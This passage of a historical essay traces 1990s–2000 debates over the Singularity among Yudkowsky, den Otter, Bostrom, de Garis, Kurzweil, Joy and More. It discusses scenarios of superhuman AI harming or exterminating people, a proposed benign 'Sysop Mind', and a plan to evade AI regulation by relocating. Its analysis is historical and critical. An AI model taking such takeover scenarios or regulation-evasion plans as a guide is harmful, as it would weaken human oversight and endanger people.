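4. Only a mind greater than human can prevent ruin. He thought the present state of the world was unstable, and would end either when people blew themselves up or when they invented better minds.
5. AI is the quickest way to get such a mind. Turning a human into the first Power would take far more sophisticated nanotechnology than one person would need to destroy the world.
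6. Every delay therefore gives the war more time to happen, and people cannot afford to be choosy about which kind of Singularity they get.

He thought humanity had "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less". Den Otter's reply preserves these dates:

| Event | Earliest or most optimistic date | Most realistic date |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology war | 2003 | before 2015 |
| Seed AI | 2006 | 2020 |
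| A human becomes the first Power | 2025 | 2040 |

Yudkowsky had little evidence for the first premise. He cited articles on nanotechnology and international security that had convinced him, but admitted that he found it hard to picture the descent into chaos. He could find no account of the stages nanotechnology would go through, or of what an army could do with it at each stage. Without one, the dates 2003 and 2015 were guesses, and no nanotechnology war occurred in either year.

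The dates changed which technology Yudkowsky wanted people to work on. In 1996 he had put improving human intelligence ahead of AI. On 5 April 1999 he told Lyle Burkhead, who still preferred intelligence amplification, that amplification took too long and that he was "in a bigger hurry". He thought it would have to begin in infancy to have much effect, and people born in 1999 would be only sixteen in 2015.

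### What the dates decide

The war comes before the AI in both columns, by three years in one and by more than five in the other, so Yudkowsky expected to lose the race if everybody carried on as before. Hurrying makes sense only if the gap is small enough for effort to close. If he had expected AI in 2010 and the war in 2040, people could have spent decades making sure the AI was safe before they switched it on. If he had expected the war in 2003 and no AI before 2020 whatever anyone did, working faster would have been useless, and it would have made more sense to prevent the war or find a way to survive it.

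The argument also depends on what the AI does after it wins. On the evening of 25 March Yudkowsky described how the Powers would treat people as "a fifty-fifty coinflip", but he still thought this chance was ten times larger than that of all the other happy outcomes combined. If his 30 per cent was the chance of surviving both the war and the Powers, he must have put the chance of reaching the Singularity at no more than about 60 per cent. If "making it" meant only reaching the Singularity, his figures imply about a 15 per cent chance of both reaching and surviving it.

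With odds like these, delay could be worth its cost. Suppose that hurrying gives a 60 per cent chance of finishing before the war and a 50 per cent chance that the AI is benign. People then survive in 30 per cent of cases. Suppose that five more years of work on the AI's motives would cut the first chance to 40 per cent but raise the second to 80. People would survive in 32 per cent of cases, and the slower project would be slightly better. (These figures are invented, apart from the coin flip.)

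Yudkowsky could reject this trade only if extra work could not improve the second chance, which was roughly what he believed. He expected a sufficiently intelligent mind to take its goals from the truth and not from its builders, so he saw little for the builders to do except avoid interfering. Although he no longer claimed that ethical Powers would be kind to people, his new case for speed therefore still depended on his old claim that nobody should try to make them kind.

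Billy Brown, another subscriber, wanted speed for almost the opposite reasons. He thought people had a very good chance of surviving nanotechnology even without an early AI, because he expected change to be gradual enough to cope with. He wasn't much afraid of Powers either. He thought a machine that could improve itself quickly would soon move on to technologies so exotic that its supply of atoms would hardly matter. He worried instead that people would go on dying until somebody achieved practical immortality.

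Bostrom answered the point about atoms on 27 March. He argued that if the Power was even slightly better off with people's atoms than without them, everybody could end up dead, unless its builders had been wise enough to make sure it was ethical. This is a strong reply, because Brown had shown only that a Power might not need the atoms much, not that it would have a reason to leave them where they were.

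### Den Otter looks after himself

Yudkowsky had written that without some kind of transhuman intelligence very soon, "we're dead meat". "Not necessarily," den Otter replied. "Not all of us anyway." He wanted a spacecraft that could carry people out of danger and keep them alive for at least ten years, and suggested a larger version of Mars Direct, the engineer Robert Zubrin's plan for reaching Mars. Research on uploading would continue during the journey and after arrival.

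Den Otter also ranked the dangers differently. He called nanotechnology "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people", but considered any Power other than himself an unacceptable threat, because nobody could predict it and everyone would be at its mercy. He thought a rational person would therefore do almost anything to delay the Singularity until he could become a Power himself. Den Otter did not care whether morality was objective, and would ignore an objective morality that required him to die.

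Yudkowsky replied within hours that the Mars plan had effectively zero chance of working, and asked why he should help build a colony so that den Otter could transcend. Brown explained the next day that an industrial civilisation needs hundreds of thousands of specialists, and that one that also does research probably needs several million people. A few refugees might live on stored supplies for ten years, but den Otter also wanted them to develop uploading, which would require the rest of the civilisation.

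Yudkowsky's more general objection was that other people could reason the same way. If only one person can become a Power, everyone has a motive to sabotage everyone else, and the result is "a snake-pit". A person chosen at random would have one chance in six billion of winning, and Yudkowsky put den Otter's chance at no more than one in a hundred. He also argued that the delay would make a war more likely, and that a Power that had once been den Otter might not be recognisably human. He concluded that even a selfish person should want an AI Power as soon as possible, almost regardless of how likely it was to be hostile.

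This conclusion depends on his claim that if Powers made from AIs are hostile, Powers made from humans almost certainly will be too. He offered no argument for it beyond "what I know of the matter". If uploaded people kept some human sympathy, several could become Powers without murdering one another. Waiting for them would then be attractive if there was time, but by his own dates there was not, because he did not expect the first until 2025 at the earliest. His case against den Otter therefore depended on the war.

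Michael Lorrey pointed out that if nobody could tolerate another person going first, nobody would ever upload. He proposed screening candidates with lie detectors and having them swear something like an oath of office. Den Otter thought this would catch only bad liars, and that even the kindest person might change after uploading and become "a genocydal Power". He preferred to gather as much wealth as possible and form a small group, bound by contract, whose members would all upload at the same moment.

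If becoming a Power can turn anybody into a killer, as den Otter argued, it can do the same to each of his own partners, and a contract would not restrain them. He admitted that he had no idea what would happen next, but said it "wouldn't be a human problem anymore".

Yudkowsky would not trust any human. He said he knew how human motivation worked and how the motivation of Elisson, his planned AI, would work, and he trusted Elisson. Less than four hours later he said it was a coin flip how the Powers would treat people. These statements are compatible, because he trusted Elisson to find the right answer but did not know whether that answer included people. Den Otter wanted to be included either way, so this would not have reassured him.

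### Thirty per cent or a tenth of one per cent

They were still arguing in January 2000, when den Otter wrote that without hard data people must assume a 50 per cent chance that AIs would cause human extinction. Yudkowsky replied, "That's good enough for me!" Den Otter explained that he thought the chance was much greater and had chosen 50 per cent because it was less controversial.

By March Yudkowsky was describing a benign AI in more detail. His "Sysop Mind" would serve humanity as an operating system serves the programs on a computer. It would give everyone as much freedom as possible and keep people from threatening one another. He put the chance that this would work at 30 per cent or more. He gave any particular person at most a 0.1 per cent chance of uploading successfully without a Sysop, even once the technology existed. He compared the choice to opening one of two boxes, and said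 only the two probabilities mattered. He hoped all the leading Extropians would agree on the answer.

Den Otter asked where the numbers came from. Yudkowsky admitted on 18 March that he had pulled the 30 per cent "out of thin air", but he defended a range of 10 to 70 per cent. He argued that anyone who went below 10 per cent would have to be 90 per cent sure the plan would fail, and that nobody knew enough to be that sure.

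That does not follow when a plan has to meet several conditions. A Sysop would work only if its builders could give a mind stable goals of their choosing, no objective morality hostile to people overrode those goals, the builders described the right goals without a serious mistake, and they finished before the war. Someone who knew nothing about these conditions might give each an even chance. If the conditions are independent, the plan then has about a 6 per cent chance of working, which is below Yudkowsky's minimum even though this person is not sure about any of the conditions.

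Den Otter objected that he would be competing only with a small financial and technological elite, not with all humanity, and that many of that elite did not understand what their machines could do. Yudkowsky answered that den Otter's chance was still 0.1 per cent at best. That estimate was based on only one person winning, so it left out den Otter's group. If fifty of a thousand equal competitors uploaded together and did not fight each other, each would have a 5 per cent chance of winning.

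Yudkowsky also estimated that a person would have a 10 to 70 per cent chance of getting 10⁴⁷ particles of matter to compute with under a Sysop, and a 0.0000001 to 0.1 per cent chance of getting 10⁵⁶ by winning den Otter's race. Multiplying each prize by its probability favours den Otter. Even at the worst odds, his race is worth 10⁴⁷ particles on average, while the Sysop at its best is worth 0.7 × 10⁴⁷. Preferring the Sysop is still reasonable, because somebody who already has 10⁴⁷ particles may have little use for a billion times as many. But people then have to decide how much they value the larger prize, which Yudkowsky had hoped to avoid by asking them to look only at the probabilities.

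Den Otter valued independence as well as survival. He thought somebody living under a Sysop would carry a partial prison in his head, and he would rather control a smaller domain, as far as possible from a potential enemy. Yudkowsky told him to think of the Sysop as an operating system instead of an enemy.

Den Otter also warned that people would not be calmed by hearing that AIs might wipe them out but would at least find the meaning of life. In a passage that den Otter quoted, Yudkowsky argued that people could not avoid facing the danger from AI for ever, and that the sooner they faced it, the less time something else would have to kill them. This version of his view left out the meaning of life, which had been his main reason for hurrying in 1996.

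### A list for people who already agreed

In March 1999 Yudkowsky told Burkhead that Singularitarianism, as far as he could define it, was about making money. He said that reaching the Singularity would take time, brains and money, and that money was what its supporters lacked most. In early April he created a mailing list to connect them with people who had money.

In *LIST*, Yudkowsky (1999) gave two dates for the list's launch. On 5 April he told subscribers that it would open on 11 April and asked them not to post before then, but the charter in the same message gives the start date as "Sunday, March 11th, 1999". "March" must be a slip, because the charter is dated 4 April and 11 April was a Sunday, while 11 March was a Thursday.

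Yudkowsky wanted the list to address three complaints about the Extropians' list: that its members talked too little about what to do now, had no resources to do anything, and sent too many poor posts. He would approve each new member himself, judging them by their time, brains, influence or money. The standards would vary with supply and demand. Enthusiasts with nothing particular to offer would face the strictest, while he would let in "any random millionaire" who thought he might be interested.

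Yudkowsky excluded most philosophy and ethics from the mailing list, along with the question of whether a future was desirable in principle. This was a reasonable way to get work done, and anyone could still argue about these subjects on the Extropians' list. But it meant that the people planning the project would not normally discuss on their own list whether it was a good idea. Most of Bostrom's and den Otter's objections were of the kind Yudkowsky referred elsewhere. Members also had to treat posts as semi-confidential unless the writer had marked them as public.

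### The Plan and the Principles

On 1 January 2000, in *SITE*, Yudkowsky (2000) announced that *The Plan to Singularity* was open to the public. The plan began with a new programming language, Flare, and an AI architecture, Aicore, which volunteers would develop as open-source software. Companies would use the AI to write and repair programs more cheaply, and their programmers would improve it in turn, until a whole industry existed from which a seed AI could grow. Yudkowsky guessed that about $100,000 would be enough to start, with $300,000 available to keep the project going for three years. He expected some public opposition and wanted supporters to resist regulation of AI or, if that failed, to evade it, moving to Australia or China if necessary.

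The target was 2010, and preferably 2005. He estimated that, if nobody intervened, nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, AI in 2020 and uploading in 2040. He thought AI could make up its ten-year lag because it was relatively easy to invest in and speed up. Uploading was thirty years behind nanotechnology and harder to accelerate, so he considered that race practically unwinnable.

Yudkowsky's own description of the work suggests that the ten-year gap would be hard to close. He wrote that building a transhuman AI would take more genius than any single breakthrough in history, and that breakthroughs come from genius or a lucky experiment. Money can pay for more programmers and faster computers, but it cannot reliably make a new idea arrive sooner. But Yudkowsky thought he already had the essential ideas, so he believed money could speed up most of the remaining work.

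The *Plan* also covers what to do if nanotechnology comes first. One proposal was to design "survival stations" in advance, most likely in space, where enough people could live and have children to continue the species. This resembles den Otter's escape to Mars, except that Yudkowsky put the survival of individuals, himself included, second. He thought that if intelligence survived anywhere in the Solar System, somebody would eventually build an AI. If so, a dollar spent on the stations might do more for the Singularity than one spent on accelerating it, though in the short term he suggested only paying for a paper about them.

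He thought the most effective preparation was to design a seed AI in advance and run it as soon as somebody built computers with nanotechnology. The computers' enormous power would make up for the AI's crude design. This plan would shorten the dangerous interval between the first nanotechnology and the Singularity, but people would then depend on a crude, untested mind.

He also thought that nanotechnology, or even the prospect of it, could set off a nuclear war. He did not expect this to wipe out humanity, and thought Australia might survive. He estimated that the war might set civilisation back ten or fifty years, whereas in December 1998 he had spoken of hundreds. The survivors would face the same race again, so he wanted to preserve what people knew about AI somewhere the war would not reach.

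In *The Singularitarian Principles*, a companion document with the same date, Yudkowsky (2000) defined a Singularitarian as somebody who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence through technology, and who works to that end. An earlier, broader definition, which was not his, had covered anybody who advocated the idea that technological progress would cause a singularity.

Two of the other principles excluded some people. The principle of Ultratechnology required that people bring about the Singularity by "button-pushing" and not by mystical means. Those who wanted Armageddon were to call themselves Armageddonists. The principle of Globalism excluded anyone who wanted a Singularity only for himself. Yudkowsky's example was a person who expects the first upload to take everything and leave the rest of humanity "out in the cold", and who intends to be that upload. Such a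 person would be a posthumanist but not a Singularitarian. Yudkowsky did not name den Otter, but the description is close to den Otter's position, which was to delay the Singularity until he could transcend. Selfish motives were acceptable as long as a member was willing to share everyone else's fate, even extermination.

### The Singularity Institute

In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky had called for a non-profit organisation to fund the work, but he was extremely reluctant to found it himself because he thought he lacked the personality for it. The Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000, and he soon added a note to the *Plan* saying that much of it was obsolete. He wrote that the Institute might not need an AI industry, and that a private research team would design the seed AI, with no current plans to make it open-source. His plans had changed because he now understood seed AI better and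 thought it might take fewer resources than he had supposed.

A page on the Effective Altruism Forum, *is rushing friendly ai our best hope of preventing grey goo*, quotes an early text by the Institute, which later turned from hastening AI to making it safe. The Institute's best guess was that its AI would pass the human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. It answered "Yes", for its own proposed design, to the question of whether transhumans would be friendly to humanity, and added that it would not exist otherwise. Yudkowsky had called the same question a coin flip in March 1999. The Institute tied its answer to a particular design, and so accepted part of what Bostrom had told Yudkowsky in December 1998, that the outcome could depend on how people built the machine.

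## 1994–2000: The camps in the press and in popular books

In March 1995 the Extropians had about 360 paid-up members, and another 500 people read their mailing list. Almost everyone else who heard of uploading or superhuman machines in the 1990s learned about them from journalists and popular authors. At first, journalists treated these ideas as the enthusiasm of some likeable Californians. By 2000 *Wired*, which had championed new technology for years, was printing a warning that technology might wipe out humanity.

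### Likeable Californians

The journalist Ed Regis attended the Extropians' first conference, in Sunnyvale, California, in 1994. Moravec gave the keynote speech, on how robots would inevitably supersede people, and Drexler also spoke. Regis's article "Meet the Extropians" appeared in *Wired* that October. According to James Hughes's essay for the IEET, it greatly increased the group's visibility. In *The Politics of Transhumanism*, Hughes quoted Regis on why Max O'Connor changed his name to Max More. More said that he was going to "get better at everything", and that the name would remind him to keep moving forward.

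*The Tomorrow People*, the Observer's cover story of 26 March (McClellan, 1995), gave British readers a fuller picture. Jim McClellan spent a Sunday in a Los Angeles apartment where members discussed what to do about their institute, which was just scraping by.

McClellan began with uploading. A member named Jay Prime Positive hoped to have several bodies, at least one of them female, and several copies of himself. McClellan explained the copies as insurance against "the inevitable Big Systems Crash". When he suggested that Extropians hated the body, More replied that he liked his own a great deal, and that people who uploaded would want new bodies containing something more effective than a brain. For readers who liked having a body, this was a better answer than the one in Yudkowsky's outline for a public letter the following year. The article doesn't discuss whether a copy would be the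 same person, although More had come to Los Angeles to write a doctorate on personal identity.

On politics, More wanted the oceans and the air to be privately owned. He argued that anybody can pollute them without paying, and that owners would use them more rationally. He denied that Extropians were elitists and said the benefits would reach everyone in the long run. McClellan called this the Thatcherite tradition of trickling down.

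McClellan hardly mentioned danger. The article described nanotechnology as molecule-sized robots that clean people's arteries, and didn't mention gray goo. More accused environmental campaigners of exaggerating doom for their own purposes, and conceded only that Extropians knew there might be problems. McClellan never used the word "Singularity", but he reported More's view that people with brain implants and robot bodies would be "as gods". Readers therefore heard about greater-than-human beings only as something they might become themselves, and nobody in the article worried that someone else might create or become one.

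McClellan teased his hosts. He compared their planned cable news programme about scientific advances to Soviet reports on tractor production, and noted that a low ceiling hampered a member's special handshake, which ended with a leap to the stars. But More argued so calmly that McClellan felt himself being drawn in, and he pointed out that scientists in respectable American laboratories were discussing the same ideas.

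*Up, up and away* (McClellan, 1995), published in the Ottawa Citizen on 1 April, is a shortened version of the same article under a new headline. The cuts affected the politics more than the tone. The editors kept the statement that More wanted to privatise the air, but cut his explanation that nobody pays for polluting it and his claim that Extropian ideas required no new physics. Both cuts made him sound less reasonable. The two newspapers count as one source because both printed one reporter's impressions of one visit.

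### Warwick and de Garis

Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, made the opposite forecast in his 1997 book *March of the Machines*, subtitled "Why the New Race of Robots Will Rule the World". He reasoned that people dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, so machines more intelligent than people would dominate people. The comparison explains how machines could take over, but not why they would want to. People inherited their appetite for territory and food from ancestors who had to compete for them, but a machine would have one only if its designers or its own development produced it.

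Hugo de Garis, who built artificial neural networks and later led a "Brain Builder Group" in Kyoto, tried to explain how the motive might arise. He wrote *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990) in May 1989, two years before the Extropians had a mailing list. An "artilect", short for "artificial intellect", was his word for a machine that could become far more intelligent than people by experimenting on its own structure and keeping the changes that worked.

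A machine that changes itself needs a standard for deciding which changes have worked. De Garis pointed out that every design has some top-level structures that no higher structure evaluates, so an artilect that alters them has no obvious way to tell whether the result is an improvement. Living things in the same position are tested only by survival, and he thought artilects might be too. Their "moral circuits" might then change until they felt no sympathy for people, and during a shortage of materials they might remove humans as the "hungriest" of the inferior species. He therefore thought Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics were useless for a machine that was making random changes to itself.

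This is a good argument about a machine that alters its basic goals at random. But a machine with the goal of keeping people safe would have a reason not to change that goal, since a changed version of itself might harm them. De Garis's argument applies to such a machine only if it misjudges which changes are safe, or faces rivals that gain an advantage by taking the risk. Both are possible. He claimed only that people could never be sure artilects would not turn on them, not that artilects probably would.

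De Garis doubted that anybody could stop the work. He thought no world state would exist in time to enforce a ban, and armed forces would insist on continuing in case the other side built cleverer "soldier robots". He hoped for at least a skeleton world government within a generation, but he thought even a successful ban would raise the question of whether humanity had a duty to begin the next stage of evolution. He expected two political factions to form around that question: "Cosmists", who would let the artilects evolve as they wished, and "Terras" (later "Terrans"), who would resist this whatever the consequences. He considered sending the Cosmists to build their machines on a distant planet, but the artilects might come back.

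De Garis's scheme reached *Wired* in an interview in 1997. In *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, Finney (1997) summarised it for the Extropians' list and compared it with Moravec's forecast that machines in space would leave the Earth alone for a while. In September 1999, under the heading *Artilects & stuff*, a subscriber posted a statement in which de Garis called a war that killed billions of people "almost inevitable" before 2100. The subscriber agreed with a wink and added that one could apparently join a Cosmist team.

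In *The Artilect War*, de Garis (2001) described how the quarrel might begin. People buy household robots and replace them every few years with cleverer models. Eventually millions of owners notice that the robots are catching up with them, and ask whether anybody should stop it. Terrans argue that the only way to be certain artilects never exterminate humanity is never to build them. Cosmists consider a refusal to build them a "cosmic tragedy". In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, de Garis predicted that the Terrans would finally try to exterminate the Cosmists, who would see this coming and arm themselves. He expected a war with later weapons and higher stakes to kill far more than the roughly 200 million people who had died for political reasons in the twentieth century.

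The death toll is a weak part of this forecast. Hydrogen bombs were the most powerful weapons of the twentieth century but caused almost none of the 200 million deaths, so deaths do not simply rise with the power of the weapons available. It is also unclear who would fight. De Garis expected the United States and China to push the research forward because neither could risk falling behind. If so, the strongest armies would be on the builders' side, and the Terrans would have to take over at least one major government before they could start a world war. A movement large enough to do that might be able to ban the research through ordinary politics instead. The other country could ignore the ban, which might lead to war, but the war would be more between rival states than between two philosophies.

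### Why de Garis belongs to no camp

De Garis called himself "schizophrenic" about brain building. He wrote that some of its possible results terrified him, but that the prospect of building "godlike creatures" filled him with religious awe and drove him to continue despite the danger.

De Garis fit none of the three camps, though he felt very strongly about the subject. The doomsday camp feared the machines themselves, whereas he forecast that people would kill one another by the billion over whether to build them. He thought this could happen even if the artilects would have been harmless. The acceleration camp shared his wish to build, but by 1999 Yudkowsky wanted to hurry so that AI would arrive before a war, while de Garis expected AI research to cause one. De Garis also did not promise that the machines would be ethical. The uploading camp could offer readers a place among the greater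 minds, but his Cosmists only build their successors and do not join them.

In the profile *Hugo de Garis*, Ben Goertzel called de Garis "a seething, bubbling mass of contradictions". That describes his feelings well, but his position is not strictly contradictory. Somebody can believe that an achievement will kill billions of people and still think it worthwhile. The position is very hard to defend, though, because the people who would be killed have not agreed to it. De Garis himself expected to die before anyone built a godlike machine.

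Other AI researchers were unimpressed. According to Knowledge (XXG)'s *Hugo de Garis*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, Chris Malcolm called de Garis's scenarios "entertaining science fiction horror stories" that had happened to catch the attention of the popular media. Warwick called the war a "hellish nightmare", but that describes how bad it would be, not how likely. A 2006 copy of Wikipedia's *Hugo de Garis* gave Warwick and Bill Joy as examples of Terrans. The label suits Joy, who wanted to stop some of the research, better than it suits Warwick, because predicting that robots will rule the world is different from trying to prevent it.

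### Kurzweil's merger

The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted a more comfortable future in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), a book for general readers. He expected a $1,000 computer to match the computing power of a human brain by about 2019. He also expected people to gradually add computers and robotics to themselves until they were superhumanly intelligent, leaving no separate race of machines to fear.

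Kurzweil based his dates on what he called the law of accelerating returns. He restated it the following year in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000), arguing that the speed of progress had been rising exponentially since technology began. Most forecasters, he thought, assume that progress will continue at its present speed because people get used to whatever speed they live with. Moore's Law was only part of his argument. He treated it as a fourfold increase in computer power every two years, while Yudkowsky's calculations had used a doubling. Over ten years, fourfold growth multiplies computer power by 1,024 and doubling by 32.

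Kurzweil estimated that the rate of major technical change was doubling about every ten years, and that the twenty-first century would therefore bring as much progress as 20,000 years at the speed of 2000. Counting each decade at the speed it reaches by its end gives roughly that figure. The first ten years count at twice the speed of 2000, the next ten at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times for the last ten, for a total of 20,460 years. If the speed rises smoothly instead, the total is about 14,800.

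Either way, half of the century's progress happens in the 2090s. If the doubling stopped in 2050 and the speed then stayed constant, the first calculation would give about 2,200 years of progress, roughly a ninth as much. So the headline figure depends mostly on the decades furthest from any evidence Kurzweil had. "Technical change" also has no agreed unit, unlike computer speed, which can at least be measured in calculations per second.

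Merging is easier to offer the public than uploading because it doesn't require a robot surgeon to remove the brain, and many readers already wore glasses or knew somebody with a pacemaker. But if the machine parts eventually do all the thinking, merging raises the same doubt as Moravec's operation about whether the person survives. It also doesn't remove the danger from other machines, since somebody might build an independent superhuman AI while most people were still adding small improvements to themselves.

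### Joy's case for giving up research

Bill Joy, a cofounder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had helped create the programming language Java. His essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" was the cover story of *Wired* in April 2000. Joy accepted the optimists' forecasts and was frightened by them, and he traced his alarm to a 1998 conversation between Kurzweil and the philosopher John Searle. Kurzweil agreed that he had helped bring the dangers to Joy's attention, and often defended Joy in public against people who thought the technologies impossible.

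Joy grouped three technologies under the initials GNR, for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. In Kurzweil's summary, the first danger was that people in college laboratories would soon be able to design new diseases. Self-copying machines on the scale of molecules would come later and might spread like a cancer outside the body. People who survived both dangers would then face robots more intelligent than themselves, with no guarantee that the robots would stay friendly.

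Self-replication makes the first two dangers worse than earlier weapons. A bomb explodes once, and somebody has to build each one. A germ or a molecular machine that copies itself can do damage out of all proportion to the resources of whoever released it, and an accident could be as bad as an attack. The main obstacle is then a lack of knowledge, which is why Joy wanted humanity to take the drastic step of relinquishing the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

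The argument fits intelligent robots less well. Copying would make them more dangerous, but the main worry about a superhuman machine is what it will decide to do, and one machine might be enough to do harm. Robots that were unable to reproduce would still pose this problem.

Subscribers to the Extropians' list had heard most of Joy's warnings before. A list post of 13 March 2000 quoted a message in which M. E. Smith noted that the warnings resembled Drexler's, but predicted that many subscribers would disagree with Joy because Joy thought the end of humanity "can and should be prevented". The next day More quoted a subscriber who considered the essay "pretty standard Luddite stuff" and was surprised only by who had written it.

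### Whether relinquishment could work

More wrote the longest Extropian reply, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (Extropy Institute, 2000). He called relinquishment unworkable because Joy's proposal required the whole species to agree, and he thought six billion people would never give up technologies that offered great benefits as well as weapons. Governments had failed to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. If only responsible people gave up the research, More argued, the knowledge would be left to people "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He concluded that open societies should develop the technologies faster and concentrate on defences.

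The nuclear comparison only partly supports More. In 2000 fewer than ten of the world's roughly 190 states had nuclear weapons, so international controls had greatly slowed their spread without stopping it. More was probably right that some people would evade a ban, but that is frightening for the reason Joy gave, since one failure might be enough to cause disaster if a weapon can copy itself.

Kurzweil objected that the ban was too broad. He thought nobody could give up nanotechnology as a field, because the trend towards smaller components was leading to it and many projects with different aims were pursuing it. He also argued that medicine depended on the same chemistry, physics and computing as the dangerous work. To support this, he quoted Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose manifesto had also impressed Joy. But Kurzweil rejected Kaczynski's conclusion that people must give up all modern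 technology, and thought they could give up very little of it.

Kurzweil therefore proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment. Engineers would agree not to build machines that could copy themselves in a natural environment, as Drexler's Foresight Institute had recommended. They would also not build self-copying machines that carried their own instructions. Under the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture", each machine would have to get its instructions from a secure central computer, which could withhold them. Kurzweil also wanted regulation, technical defences and computer-assisted police surveillance.

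These rules would help against accidents but would do little to stop somebody who put the instructions inside the machine to cause a disaster. More admitted that careless or hostile developers would refuse to follow even them. Unlike Joy's ban, the rules would let people working on defences carry on legally.

Kurzweil took some comfort from computer viruses. They too copied themselves, and people had once feared they would destroy the networks, but he estimated that the harm they did was less than a tenth of one per cent of the good computers did. He expected people to respond much more vigorously to something deadly. They probably would, but the defenders of computer networks had learned from thousands of attacks, and could try again after each one. The average harm from many small attacks is little help in estimating the chance of one that nobody survives.

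John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the social researcher Paul Duguid thought both sides were ignoring society. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), they recalled that in the 1950s enthusiasts had predicted a small nuclear power plant in every home, while pessimists had predicted nuclear apocalypse. Instead, protesters, worried neighbours, regulators and treaties had slowed nuclear power to a crawl. They added that genetically modified crops had looked unstoppable a year earlier, but consumers had since boycotted them and Monsanto had suspended research on sterile seeds.

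This is evidence against Joy, and also against More and Kurzweil, who had argued that nobody could hold back a profitable technology. Ordinary politics had held back both nuclear power and genetically modified crops without a world government or an agreement of the whole species. But nuclear power stations are large, expensive and easy to find, and seed companies need customers. A small laboratory could work with a designed germ without a large site or public approval.

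Brown and Duguid also accused futurists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", assuming that once somebody has taken the first step, the rest are trivial. Computer simulations had shown that molecular machines were possible in theory, they wrote, but no one had laid out in detail how to build working ones. Computer science was about as far as ever from a robot with the common sense of a five-year-old. This was a fair description of machines in 2000, but Joy was worried about what they would be like by 2030.

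Their best point was that a warning can prevent what it predicts. Thomas Malthus had forecast starvation and H. G. Wells a society crushed by technology, and they thought both men had helped prevent these futures by alarming people. On this view, Joy was useful even if he was wrong. But this also makes it hard to learn whether a warning was justified, because the absence of the disaster does not by itself refute it.

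### Whether it would be right

Max More thought relinquishment would be wrong even if it worked, because billions of people were suffering from diseases that the forbidden research might cure. He wrote that he too worried about the extinction of human beings, and saw it happening every day, "one by one", through ageing and death.

The phrase conflates individual deaths with extinction. When individuals die, others are born and the species continues, whereas extinction also prevents all future generations from living. But individual deaths still count, and their weight can be roughly calculated. About 50 million people died each year around 2000. Suppose, very generously to More, that the research would have prevented all these deaths, and that relinquishment delayed it by ten years. Because of the delay, 500 million people would die, about 8 per cent of everyone then alive. If only people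 alive at the time count, the delay is justified when it reduces the chance of extinction by more than about eight percentage points. If future generations count too, a much smaller reduction is enough.

More would have rejected this calculation, partly because he thought global relinquishment had practically no chance of succeeding. He also found mere survival "ethically and spiritually inadequate", and wrote that relinquishment might not be the most ethical choice even if it improved humanity's odds. Evidence about nanotechnology would not have settled this ethical disagreement. More thought Joy valued safety, stability and caution above all, while he himself valued relief from suffering and the drive to overcome human limits.

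The computer scientist Michael Dertouzos gave a different reason for carrying on. In the excerpts in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he argued that people still cannot say whether cars have been good or bad on balance, so they cannot decide in advance which technologies to forgo. This doubt applies equally to claims that the benefits will be worth the risk. His argument for proceeding is also stronger when people can reverse a mistake.

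### Dates, threats and credentials

Kurzweil's date of 2019 and Joy's date of 2030 for intelligent robots both fell within most readers' lifetimes, so readers could expect to benefit or suffer themselves. De Garis put his war before 2100, which made it a worry for their grandchildren. Both of the nearer dates rested on computing power. Davies pointed out in a letter to *Wired*, printed in *Letters to the Editor*, that much of the best AI research did not use the full power of existing computers. Researchers lacked understanding, and the falling price of computing could not be used to predict when they would gain it.

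The Extropians McClellan wrote about in 1995 wanted to live for ever because they expected to enjoy it, and Jay Prime Positive thought they would "throw the best parties". When More replied to Joy in 2000, he presented the same wish as compassion for the sick, much as Yudkowsky had advised writers to do that January.

Joy relied most on his position, whether or not he intended to. Kurzweil remarked that the warnings were not entirely new and drew attention because of who gave them. He compared Joy to the financier George Soros, who received similar attention when he criticised capitalism. People tend to believe a witness who speaks against his own interest. But Joy's expertise was in software and computers, so it was little help in judging whether his fears of germs and molecular machines were sound. Max More complained that Joy had ignored years of work on those dangers and had never contacted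 the Extropy Institute before addressing "the masses".

De Garis also claimed to see further than most people because he built brains for a living, but that work raised a doubt about his sincerity. In June 2000, when the Discovery Channel was about to broadcast a documentary on his "gigadeath" war, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote that de Garis and Joy seemed to treat the subject as a game and to enjoy looking concerned on camera, and that he saw no sign that either cared about preventing the holocausts they predicted. This is unfair to Joy, who had proposed a remedy, though Yudkowsky thought their remedies too unrealistic to take seriously.

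### How readers responded

*Wired* had looked like an ally of the Extropians less than a year before Joy's essay. In June 1999 one of its editors, Alex Heard, asked the list for help with an issue on futurism. He wanted to ask "unapologetically" why people did not yet have longer lives, personal flying machines and trips into space, according to the request as Michael Lorrey quoted it in his reply. Later that year the magazine described the Extropians as "techno-believers with boundless faith", and Robert Owen told the list he had no objection to the phrase. Brown and Duguid thought the magazine's change from cheering to warning was important in itself.

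The response to Joy's essay is the clearest evidence that people outside these circles were paying attention. On 14 March, just after reading it, Ken Clements told the list that he expected it to be "a watershed event". The July issue of *Wired* had about ten pages of responses from 85 readers. One subscriber, describing them in *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), had expected readers to attack Joy, as the list had, and was disappointed that most were favourable. The novelist Bruce Sterling approved of a technologist having his moral crisis beforehand. Vinge liked Kurzweil's idea of fine-grained relinquishment, but warned against any form whose enforcers would have to exempt themselves.

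These responses show that a warning about extinction could win sympathy from people who liked technology. They don't show what the public thought, because the magazine's editors chose them and people who write letters are not typical readers. Yudkowsky had expected in 1996 that doom would hold the public's attention, and here it did. He had also expected the hope of uploading to calm people, but the published responses the subscriber quoted were about which research to restrict.

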